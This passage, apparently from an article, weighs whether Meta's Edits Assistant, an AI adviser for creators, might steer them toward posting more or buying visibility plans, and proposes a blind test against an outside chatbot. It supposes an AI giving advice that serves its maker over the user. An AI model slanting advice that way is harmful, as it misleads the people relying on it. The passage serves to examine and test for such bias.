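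Meta also sells visibility. BGR says that Advanced subscribers get "algorithm priority". Meta itself lists a chance to appear in Facebook's feed, easier discovery in search and a bold follow button on Facebook reels. When Instagram introduced its $3.99 subscription, it said that nothing would change for people who don't pay, but we can't tell from that how the business plans affect everyone else. If subscribers take up more of a feed, other accounts may get less space.

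A creator who asks why their reach has fallen could therefore get advice about hooks or a suggestion to buy a plan. Meta's list doesn't include subscription recommendations from Edits Assistant. If the assistant does recommend a plan, creators should treat that as advertising and ask what they could change for free.

### The case for Meta as an adviser

Despite these conflicts, Meta may be the best-informed adviser a creator can find. It can compare results across millions of accounts, while a human consultant might know those of a few dozen. It could also use randomized trials to find and drop suggestions that don't work. An outside chatbot would need Meta's help to do this.

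Independent advisers also have interests, so a creator who rejected every adviser with something to gain would have few left. A consultant who charges by the hour, for example, earns more from a complicated plan, and companies that make chatbots sell subscriptions.

Meta's knowledge helps creators only if the assistant uses it, and it is unclear how much it can use. Creators can check a view count against Insights, but they can't easily find out why the assistant suggested one idea before another. Its advice could favor Meta even if every statement were true, for example if it often suggested making another reel and never suggested taking a week off.

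Researchers could test for this by asking Edits Assistant questions in which a creator's goal conflicts with more viewing on Instagram. For example, a creator might want to earn the same income from half as many posts, or to move their audience to a newsletter. They would give an outside chatbot the same goals and account figures, then ask people to rate both tools' answers without knowing which tool wrote them.

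If Edits Assistant recommended posting more in 70 of 100 answers and the chatbot did so in 40, that would be good evidence of a difference, but it wouldn't prove that Meta intended the difference. A model can also learn to favor frequent posting from the marketing advice in its training data. An individual creator can run a simpler check by asking the assistant for the best reasons to post less, or to publish the next video somewhere else.
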